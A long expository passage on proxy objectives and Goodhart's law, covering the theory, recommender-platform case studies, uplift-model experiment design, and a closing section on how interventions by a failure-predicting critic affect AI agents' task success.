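Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while optimising the others. The other is to keep changing the proxy so that it counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

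sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

Sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommender example it equals 1/(2s_i), so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. At the start, it is 0.25 for the counted attributes and 0.07 for the omitted ones. At the best state, all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that optimising a proxy eventually does harm under plausible assumptions, but argues that compactness is the wrong test for when this happens. In one of his examples, utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither attribute can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. An owner who began with 2 of each ends up slightly better off, with a utility of 4.25 instead of 4, because y could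 fall by only 2. An owner who began with 3 of each loses 1.75. Compactness holds in both cases, so the owner can't use it to predict whether the proxy will do harm.

In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility even though the proxy omits x. Compactness is also too strict in one respect, because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can fail for those functions too.

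Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave the owner worse off than doing nothing. The condition probably holds for a mobile operator that maximises short-term revenue and ignores network reliability, because no price rise would make up for a network that never works. It probably wouldn't hold if the omitted attribute were the colour of the operator's shop signs.

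None of these theorems shows when a proxy will fail. Neth also points out that fixing the problem by changing the proxy requires measuring the attributes and their sensitivities, and people usually choose a proxy because these are hard to measure. He prefers the less ambitious rule of stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling.

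### When rare, large errors dominate

The best-of-100 calculation assumed normally distributed noise, in which very large errors almost never occur. Some measures have far larger ones. An advertisement's click count might usually be off by a few clicks but occasionally by a million, because an automated program clicked on it all night. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function:

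e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on this tail. They call the law weak when optimising the measure far enough becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful.

The next table compares two proxies for the same normally distributed goal, each with an error independent of the goal. One has a normal error with the same variance as the goal. The other has a heavy-tailed error that exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1.

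| Candidates with a proxy score above | Average goal score, normal noise | Average goal score, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With normally distributed error, an extremely high proxy score requires both a very good candidate and a large error in its favour. With the heavy-tailed error, a huge error alone is a much more likely explanation, so the candidates with the highest scores are barely better than average.

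Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both patterns for selection above a rising threshold, assuming the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value among the selected candidates returns to the average for all candidates. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the selected candidates' average rises without limit. They note that real errors probably aren't independent of the goal. They also mention a bounded proxy as a way to prevent the first result in AI training. An advertiser can do something similar by counting at most one click per person per day.

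Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two specific models and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal among those selected | Average goal among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
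| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

In their first model, the goal and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the threshold m is high,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as in the best-of-100 calculation. In this benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.14 among those with a proxy score above 10. A firm that shortlists these high scorers can be confident that they are good, but their scores are little help in ranking them.

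The result requires the goal to vary more than the error, or at least a + c to be positive. The sum a + c is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. If it is negative, the two moved in opposite directions from the start, and the goal falls as the proxy rises even though both distributions have light tails. This is true of the risk score in groups A to D.

The second model produces strong Goodhart. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the heavy-tailed error tends to be largest for candidates with the lowest goal scores. With the same 1/x² tail as before, candidates with a proxy score above 20 have an average goal score of about 0.0025. Clickbait could work like this if the emptiest articles had the most exaggerated headlines. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this model, because an extreme error then requires an even lower goal score.

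*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on this work to argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a limit on optimisation. The theorems don't establish that default. They allow anything from no Goodhart effect to a strong one, depending on the tail of the error and how the error relates to the goal. They also describe what happens as the threshold rises forever, whereas a firm choosing among 100 offers applies much less pressure. The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is harder to dismiss, because data contain few examples of the extreme errors that matter most.

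Maier and colleagues also explain that the proxy isn't always to blame when a model performs badly. A trained model only approximately satisfies its objective, because it can represent only certain functions, its data are incomplete and training stops before it finds the best solution. A recommender with a perfect target could still fail on a kind of video missing from its training data. A firm that blamed the target for this failure would replace the target instead of collecting better data.

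### YouTube and Facebook change their targets

Platforms that rank videos and posts have optimised heavily for several proxies, which have failed in most of the ways described above. In 2011 YouTube was optimising for clicks and views, as one of its presenters recalls in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*. YouTube's blog post *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks, including through suggestive thumbnails, even if people soon stopped watching. A later company post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on video after video of fans talking about it in their bedrooms. Each of those clicks counted as a success, although none of the videos showed the highlights.

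In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a factor in its recommendations. The new system considered how a video contributed to a whole viewing session, including the videos people watched next. According to YouTube, views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. The drop in views would have looked like a failure under the old target.

Creators began adapting to watch time too. Some made their videos shorter so viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire, since a padded video can lose its audience. That makes watch time harder to game than clicks, but people can still spend time on videos they later regret. One YouTube engineer, for example, admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

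YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five. Most people never answer a survey, so the company trained a model to predict the answers they would have given. It tests the predictions on responses held back from training. This brings the target closer to the goal but adds another model with its own errors. If the recommender selects the videos with the highest predicted ratings, it will also select videos whose ratings the model overestimates, as in the best-of-100 calculation.

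Facebook chose a different replacement, announcing in January 2018 that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and family, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Software can't measure whether a conversation is meaningful, so the ranking relied on comments, reactions and reshares, but angry arguments also produce many comments. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, using leaked internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and that some publishers and political parties had altered their posts to suit it. These accounts fit adversarial Goodhart, but they can't show how angry the feed would have become under the old ranking.

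### What Twitter's ranking selected

A direct comparison of two rankings gives clearer evidence. In February 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order without seeing which timeline they came from.

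| Measure | Engagement timeline compared with newest-first timeline, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
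| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was a weak proxy for what users said they wanted across all tweets, and a misleading one for political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform compared with the newest-first timeline, so a team that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

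Milli and colleagues expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the engagement timeline, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Readers reported feeling slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as before. Asking people what they want therefore also produced an incomplete target, because it left out exposure to opposing views. The researchers couldn't tell whether people would have welcomed more civil posts from opponents, because they had only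 about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had already picked half of those for engagement.

The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were paid online workers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It shows which tweets the ranking selected and how people felt immediately after reading each one, but it can't show lasting effects on their politics.

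### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed. The sample had 4,965 active users in 2023, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Nature Asia reports that people given the algorithmic feed engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on their views or on whom they followed.

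Earlier experiments with Meta found that turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram barely changed political attitudes. But if an algorithm changes people early on, for example by leading them to follow new accounts, turning it off later won't reveal the effect. For the same reason, restoring the old ranking may not undo the damage from a bad target.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested the feedback between rankings and behaviour in controlled experiments. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This result supports the idea that the target itself contributes to the problem, although the experimental rankings were much simpler than those on a real platform.

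In the largest test of alternatives, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test different feed rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants got either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Others inserted reliable news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

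Averaged over the five alternatives, dislike of political opponents relative to one's own side fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the two sides narrowed by about 1.5 points, equal to roughly two and a half years of the recent American increase. The effects on time spent differed between platforms:

| Platform | Change in active time |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
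| Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| X | +0.32 minutes a day |

If X's ranking had been maximising time spent, rearranging the feed should have reduced it. The increase suggests that X could have had more engagement and less hostility at once. Its ranking was probably falling short even on a measure that platforms value, in which case part of the fault would lie outside the proxy. X may instead have been maximising something else, such as engagement on phones, which the extension couldn't reach.

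Participants given the alternative rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts challenging stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Only three of the ten outcomes they had planned to examine changed significantly, so an effect on polarisation this small needs to be replicated. The effect could be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, since creators would then have a reason to write different posts.

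Search engines have a similar problem with clicks now that AI-generated answers often make a click unnecessary. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) compares a new success measure with the number of sessions per user in 12 live experiments. The new measure counts a search as successful if the person probably found the answer without clicking. In one experiment clicks improved while predicted successes declined, and in another an older click-based measure got worse while predicted successes improved. The two measures of success agreed more often when the experiment changed the ranking than when it changed the interface or the advertising.

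### The case for engagement measures

Platforms have good reasons to keep using engagement. Every visit produces clicks and viewing time, whereas few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven platforms. It describes a lot of unused potential in signals such as survey answers, but also serious obstacles, including the quantity and quality of the data.

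Engagement can also help a platform keep its users. A person who felt cheated by clickbait every day might eventually stop visiting, so a team that tests its rankings on return visits is partly protected against the worst short-term tricks. YouTube lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its algorithm's two goals. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, a director says the company judges long-term value by whether people return and feel that the service delivered. He adds that no single metric is a good indicator of value, and mentions viewers who keep watching a video for a payoff that never comes.

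Several experiments suggest that engagement and satisfaction can rise together. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction, watch time and retention improved when a short-video platform added predicted questionnaire answers to its recommender for 5.1% of its traffic. That test lasted only seven days, too short to show whether people would tire of the new recommendations.

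*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that better recommendations at Netflix increased hours watched, days with at least one play and the number of different titles people watched. Viewing also shifted away from the most popular titles. The engagement gains held steady or grew during the experiment, whereas one would expect them to shrink if the system had found a trick that viewers soon saw through. Subscribers pay Netflix every month whether they watch or not, so its interests may be closer to theirs than the interests of a platform that sells advertisements by the minute.

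Retention is still a proxy for what users value. People may return to a site out of habit or because their friends are there, and Twitter's users spent more time with a timeline whose political tweets they would rather not have seen. Whether this is a failure depends partly on whose goal the ranking is meant to serve. If a company wants advertising revenue, time spent may be an excellent target, even when users regret the time or the resulting hostility harms the public. YouTube acknowledges a goal beyond engagement and satisfaction when it declines to recommend flat-Earth videos, however highly their viewers rate them.

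## Testing a target before and after launch

To test a target, a firm has to make decisions with it and measure the goal. The safest order is to try the intervention on a random sample of customers, use the results to compare several targeting policies, and then launch the best one while leaving a random group untreated. These steps take time and lose the firm some business, so teams are tempted to rely on predictive accuracy, which they can calculate from old records in an afternoon.

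### Offline accuracy and live results

*150 successful machine learning models* (2019) summarises a paper by staff of the travel website Booking.com about the models the company had deployed. Introducing a model brought good returns, but making it more accurate didn't reliably increase them. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports that across 46 comparisons between versions of 23 models, the correlation between the gain in offline performance and the gain in bookings per visitor was −0.1.

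The Booking.com researchers suggest several reasons for the near-zero correlation. A mature model may already have captured most of the available value, or the old and new versions may agree about nearly everyone, so that few customers see any difference. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle people. And some models got better at predicting a proxy. One learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing, which attracted clicks, presumably from people comparing them, but reduced bookings. The correlation describes refinements to models that were already good enough to use, so it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

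*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example from Meta, where researchers tried to predict the results of experiments on a conversational assistant before any user saw the new versions. They trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether someone would start another session within six hours, then used it to score each version's answers to 4,832 fixed test cases. In 113 later comparisons, the raw score made confident predictions in the wrong direction 31 times, while a formula that combined it with three other features made none.

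All of the raw score's 31 errors came from the 35 comparisons between models in different capability tiers, and the formula's extra features included the tier. Within a tier, the raw score made no such errors, and the formula was barely better than the raw score. A team that had checked the score only on small changes to one model would have had good reason to trust it, but would then have misjudged nearly every large change.

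### How many customers a pilot needs

In a pilot, the firm makes the offer to a random half of a sample and compares churn in the two halves, or arms. If each arm has n customers and churn is about p, the difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

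n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Detecting a fall in churn from 20% to 18% therefore takes 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02² = 6,400 customers in each arm. Halving the difference to one percentage point quadruples the number to 25,600.

Detecting differences between subgroups takes far more customers. Suppose half the customers have monthly contracts and half have yearly ones, and the firm wants to know whether the offer works better for one group. Each group's effect is estimated from half the data, and the comparison combines the errors of both estimates, so detecting a two-point difference between the effects takes 25,600 customers per arm, and a one-point difference takes 102,400. A firm that only has to pick the better group, without showing that the two differ, can run a smaller pilot.

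### Comparing policies on the same pilot

One pilot can test many targeting policies, including ones that the firm thinks of afterwards. Let a(x) equal 1 if a policy makes the offer to customers with features x and 0 if it doesn't, and let T_i equal 1 if customer i got the offer in the pilot. The analyst keeps the customers whose random assignment happened to match the policy and applies inverse propensity weights, as in the correction for past calls:

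Estimated churn under the policy = (1/n) × Σ w_i Y_i

where n is now the size of the whole pilot, and w_i is 1 / P(T_i = a(x_i)) if T_i = a(x_i) and 0 otherwise. The result is the policy's value, measured here in churn. With profit per customer in place of Y_i, the same formula gives the value in money.

The earlier pilot had 1,000 customers from each of groups A to D, half of whom got the offer. Suppose its results happened to match the true rates exactly.

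| Group | Left, of 500 without the offer | Left, of 500 with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 210 |
| B | 100 | 60 |
| C | 25 | 25 |
| D | 50 | 35 |

To estimate the leaving rate if only group B gets the offer, the analyst adds the 60 leavers in B who got it to the 200 + 25 + 50 = 275 leavers in the other groups who didn't. Everyone had an even chance of getting the offer, so each leaver counts twice, and the estimated rate is 2 × 335 / 4,000 = 16.75%. If only group A gets the offer, the rate is 2 × (210 + 100 + 25 + 50) / 4,000 = 19.25%. This is worse than making no offers, which gives 18.75%.

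The uplift curve shows how a ranking performs at every length of list. The analyst sorts the pilot customers by a model's score and, for the top k, calculates

Uplift(k) = (r0/n0 − r1/n1) × k

Verhelst and colleagues use n0 and n1 for the numbers of customers among the top k without and with the offer, and r0 and r1 for how many of each left. An effect model would rank the groups B, D, C, A.

| Top k customers | Churn without the offer | Churn with the offer | Uplift(k) | Uplift(k) if ranked by risk (A, B, D, C) |
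|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100/500 = 20% | 60/500 = 12% | 80 | −20 |
| 2,000 | 150/1,000 = 15% | 95/1,000 = 9.5% | 110 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 175/1,500 = 11.7% | 120/1,500 = 8% | 110 | 90 |
| 4,000 | 375/2,000 = 18.8% | 330/2,000 = 16.5% | 90 | 90 |

Both curves end at 90, the number of customers saved if everyone gets the offer. The firm should compare the curves at the number of offers it can afford. The curves are as noisy as the estimated effects, and the analyst has to calculate them on customers outside the model's training data.

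If the firm then wants to test two policies live, it can use far fewer customers by including only those the policies would treat differently, as Booking.com does. Suppose the policies differ for a tenth of customers, and the better one lowers churn in that group by two percentage points. Averaged over all customers, the difference is only 0.2 points, which takes 640,000 customers per arm to detect. A test limited to the affected tenth needs 6,400 per arm, or 12,800 in all, and the firm can find them by scoring 128,000 customers.

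### Lists that change with each training run

Uplift models can select different customers each time a firm retrains them. Pacella and colleagues measured this variation over 50 training runs of each model. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of customers selected in both by the number selected in at least one.

| Model | Overlap | Average revenue gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of the four combinations of offer and outcome | 0.54 | €3,706 |
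| Two separate models | 0.32 | €3,517 |
| Transformed outcome, discriminant analysis | 0.63 | €3,406 |
| Transformed outcome, logistic regression | 0.61 | €3,387 |

An overlap of 0.54 means that two lists of 100 customers share about 70 names, and an overlap of 0.32 means that they share about 48. The percentage of customers who get the same decision in both runs is a misleading alternative to overlap, because most customers are on neither list. It was 97% for another model whose lists also had an overlap of 0.32.

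Some of this turnover is harmless, because swapping two customers with nearly equal effects makes little difference. The dataset also had only 7,043 customers, so firms with more customers may see more stable lists. Averaging the scores from several training runs should make a list more stable, and the firm can use the pilot to estimate the value of the averaged policy, as it would for any other policy.

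### When staff can't help everyone

The best model also depends on how many people the organisation can serve. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people. Each has a 10% chance of requesting a service, or 60% if an algorithm flags them for outreach. The algorithm perfectly ranks people by their need for the service, which ranges from 0 to 1, and staff choose among the requests at random.

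Flagging the top 40 people produces 40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1 = 30 requests. If staff can serve 40, ten places go unused, and flagging the top 60 would fill them. If staff can serve only ten, the best number to flag is 30, because flagging more people adds requests from those with less need, which crowd out requests from those with more need. Flagging 40 instead of 60 in the first case lowers the total need served from 26 to 21, while flagging 40 instead of 30 in the second lowers it only from 7.1 to 7.0.

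Chan and colleagues simulated a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 hospital stays in New York. They compared two models with AUCs of 0.826 and 0.806. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. But when a physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 of 200 patients in a shift, the assistant caught 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more, using the model with the lower AUC.

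AUC summarises performance across every possible cut-off, but a hospital with so few checks to spare should flag only about the top 5% to 8% of patients, where the second model was better. A retention team that can make 500 calls a week should compare models on roughly the 500 customers each ranks highest. The simulation relied on a clinician's estimates of how staff respond to alerts, and it counted sepsis patients seen in time without measuring how much each benefited.

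### Launching with an untreated group

At launch, the firm should withhold the offer from a small random sample of the customers whom the policy selects. When the treated group is much larger than the untreated one, nearly all the noise comes from the untreated group, so the formula needs a factor of 8 instead of 16. Detecting a fall in the share of customers who leave from 20% to 18% then takes about 3,200 untreated customers. If the offer works as expected, the firm will lose about 64 of them whom the offer would have kept.

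Withholding offers from the same people for a year shows the policy's cumulative effect, including what happens when discounts end. A group redrawn each month can't show this, because many of its members will have had offers before. The firm should also make the offer to a few randomly chosen customers whom the policy rejects, so that it can find out if the offer starts to work for them.

Some launches need a further comparison group. Booking.com found that slowing its website by about 30% reduced conversion by around 0.5%, so a model can make good recommendations and still lose bookings by taking too long. The company therefore adds a group of users for whom the website doesn't run the model. Comparing this group with one for whom the model runs but changes nothing visible isolates the effect of the delay.

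### Measures that can stop a launch

The target may improve at the expense of something else, so the firm should also choose a few secondary measures, such as complaints or refunds, and stop a launch if they get too much worse. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests of a Microsoft tool that suggests code as programmers type. In one test, dismissed suggestions per user fell by 10.06% with a new model and display. A tool that suggested nothing would have no dismissals, so the team also tracked how much suggested code people accepted and kept. The estimates for this were slightly negative. None of these changes was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of measures it was testing.

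A veto needs enough data to work. Suppose 1% of customers normally complain and an offer raises this to 1.3%. With 6,400 customers in each arm, the test would miss the increase nearly two-thirds of the time, so finding no significant increase would be weak evidence that complaints hadn't risen. A better rule is to decide in advance the largest increase the firm would accept, and to launch only if the confidence interval rules out anything larger.

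### How a launched model changes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts, for example, affect which roads people take. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which a firm trains a model and deploys it, which changes the data. D(θ) is the distribution of data after the firm deploys a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable when θ is already the best fit to D(θ), so retraining on that data doesn't change the model.

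In the segment described earlier, 40% of customers leave without a call and 10% leave after one. Suppose the firm calls everyone with a predicted risk above 25% and retrains the model each month on only the previous month's records. At first the model predicts 40%, so the firm calls the whole segment and 10% leave. The retrained model predicts 10%, so the firm stops calling and 40% leave. The next model predicts 40% again, the firm resumes calling, and the predictions keep alternating between 40% and 10%.

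A smoother policy can settle in a bad place. Suppose the firm calls a random share of the segment equal to its predicted risk, s. Churn is then

0.4 − 0.3s

The monthly predictions start at 40%, go to 28%, 31.6% and 30.5%, and settle at about 30.8%. At that point the model is stable and accurate. But the firm is calling fewer than a third of these customers, although calling all of them would cut churn to 10%.

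Retraining converges here because changing the model changes the data only slightly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives the usual condition for convergence, which is that the data distribution must be insensitive to the model's parameters relative to the curvature of the loss. The first policy violates this condition because a small change in the prediction can switch every call on or off.

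Leaving a random group of customers uncalled breaks the cycle. Churn in this group stays at 40% however many other customers the firm calls, so a model trained on it keeps estimating S0(x). *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, such a baseline predictor is stable under retraining even though it doesn't minimise prediction error on data collected after deployment. If the firm calls 95% of the segment, the calls will cut churn to 11.5%, and a correct baseline prediction of 40% will look badly wrong. A team that monitors accuracy across all customers may therefore replace a good model.

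The untreated group is a less reliable baseline if the campaign affects it too. If customers tell their friends about the discounts, people in the untreated group may threaten to leave in the hope of getting one, and their churn will no longer show what would have happened without the campaign.

### Signs that the proxy and the goal have separated

A change in the ratio between the proxy and the goal is an early warning. In 2024, the German retailer OTTO split its traffic into five random groups, with about 5.3 million impressions each, to find out which offline measures predicted live results. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports that higher recall among the top 20 recommendations, a common offline measure, predicted more clicks but a lower conversion rate. The total number of items sold still rose. With the two sales pages discussed earlier, the share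 of trial users who paid also fell, but so did the number of customers. A falling ratio is therefore a reason to check the total and base the decision on it.

Another sign of a poor proxy is that it moves when the thing it is meant to measure hasn't changed. In the Copilot tests, hiding suggestions that a programmer had already ignored cut dismissals by 22.4%, with no change to the model. Programmers may well have welcomed this, but the drop wasn't evidence that the suggestions were better.

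A firm can also record what the proxy predicted for each experiment and what happened to the goal, grouped by the kind of change. When the prediction and the result disagree, Li and colleagues recommend checking first whether the label represents the outcome the firm cares about, then whether the model misjudges new kinds of behaviour, and then whether the test cases differ from real use. They put the label first because no later adjustment can repair a bad one.

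### When no experiment is possible

Organisations that can't withhold an intervention can often randomise its timing. If a call centre needs three months to work through a list, it can call people in random order and compare those it has reached with those still waiting. It can also randomise which staff see the model's scores, although that comparison is less reliable when there are few staff.

Raji and colleagues point out a difficulty with policies that use a model's score to assign an intervention without any randomisation. Everyone above the threshold gets the intervention and nobody below it does, so no two customers have the same score and different treatment. One remedy is to compare customers just above the threshold with customers just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If 22% of customers leave just above a threshold of 0.30 and 26% just below it, the offer probably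 cuts churn by about four percentage points for customers near 0.30. This comparison doesn't show the offer's effect on customers who score 0.60.

The firm can also compare churn before and after launch, ideally alongside the change in a region without the campaign. If churn fell from 20% to 18% where the firm launched and from 20% to 19% elsewhere, the campaign's estimated effect is a reduction of one percentage point, provided that both regions would otherwise have followed the same trend.

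Weighting old records is riskier. Pacella and colleagues tried it by treating monthly contracts as a retention offer. On average, every uplift model lost money, while a simple score that predicted who would both have a monthly contract and stay appeared to earn €28,180. That score probably selected so many customers with monthly contracts that few others were left for comparison, so the €28,180 may be largely an artefact. Pacella and colleagues advise caution about these results. If a firm has only old records, it should prefer interventions that are cheap, unlikely to do harm and easy to stop.

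### A checklist for reviewing another team's target

- What is the goal, in one sentence, and which column serves as the label?
- If the model predicted that column perfectly, which decisions could still be wrong?
- Which past decisions affected the label, and which records does the team train on as a result?
- How did the policy do in a randomised comparison with simple alternatives, such as choosing at random, treating everyone and treating nobody?
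- Do those results apply to the number of people the organisation can actually serve?
- How many names stay on the list when the team retrains the model?
- Which secondary measures can stop the launch, and did the team set their limits before seeing the results?
- Who remains untreated after launch, for how long, and who will look at their outcomes?
- What result would persuade the team to give up this target?

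## Proxy objectives in training and supervising AI systems

Some developers supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, much as a retention team works through a list of likely churners. A second model, called a critic, predicts whether the agent will fail, and the system steps in when the predicted risk is high. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic with an AUC of 0.94, which means it was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones. Acting on its warnings still cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

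### Interrupting an agent that may fail

The researchers trained the critic on 7,636 steps from past runs and labelled each step by whether the run ended in failure. The critic therefore estimates the risk of failure, but not the effect of an interruption.

When the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could step in up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tried each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with corrected ones. The table shows each agent's success rate without interventions, then with the best of these four versions.

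| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (research tasks that need the web and other tools) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (chores in a simulated household) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without interventions. Let r be the share of those failures that the interventions turn into successes (recoveries), and d the share of successes that they turn into failures (disruptions). Recoveries then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d, so

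change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

A recovery corresponds to a persuadable customer and a disruption to a sleeping dog. If p is the baseline risk S0, the formula gives U, the share of customers saved minus the share driven away. The change is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, interventions rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and caused failure in about 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (d). At these rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails on its own more than 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%, of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the expected gain was 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56 = 4.5 percentage points. In the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. With the same r and d, the success rate of an agent that failed only half the time would fall by 22 points.

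The formula is an accounting identity, so it always fits the runs that supplied r and d. Using a pilot to predict later results is the real test, and the evidence that this works comes from one benchmark. The pilot was also small, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. Its figures are consistent with three runs of each task, and chance could easily produce a difference of 7 between the two counts. The large losses are much clearer than the later gain of 2.8 points, which Vasudev and colleagues treat as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate.

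All the disruptions analysed came from runs in which the agent would have succeeded by its first or second step. In one case, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. After the critic objected, the agent started searching and ran out of steps without giving an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

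A better critic would help only a little. Interrupting Qwen-3-8B at random, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49% on HotPotQA, compared with 51% when the critic chose the moments. Even with perfect predictions, so that the system interrupted only runs that were going to fail, the three agents would have gained 4 to 8 points, because some of those runs would have failed even after an interruption.

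Choosing the better of two finished runs has more potential, because nothing interrupts the agent. Perfect choices would have added 7 to 11 points. When the researchers used the critic's scores to choose, one agent gained 1.5 points and another lost 2.6. The choice mattered in only 11 and 8 tasks, too few to show whether a real critic can choose well.

This is the basic churn mistake, since the critic predicted the wrong quantity before any optimisation. Goodhart's law applies once developers train a system to score well on a proxy.

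### Training on human judgements

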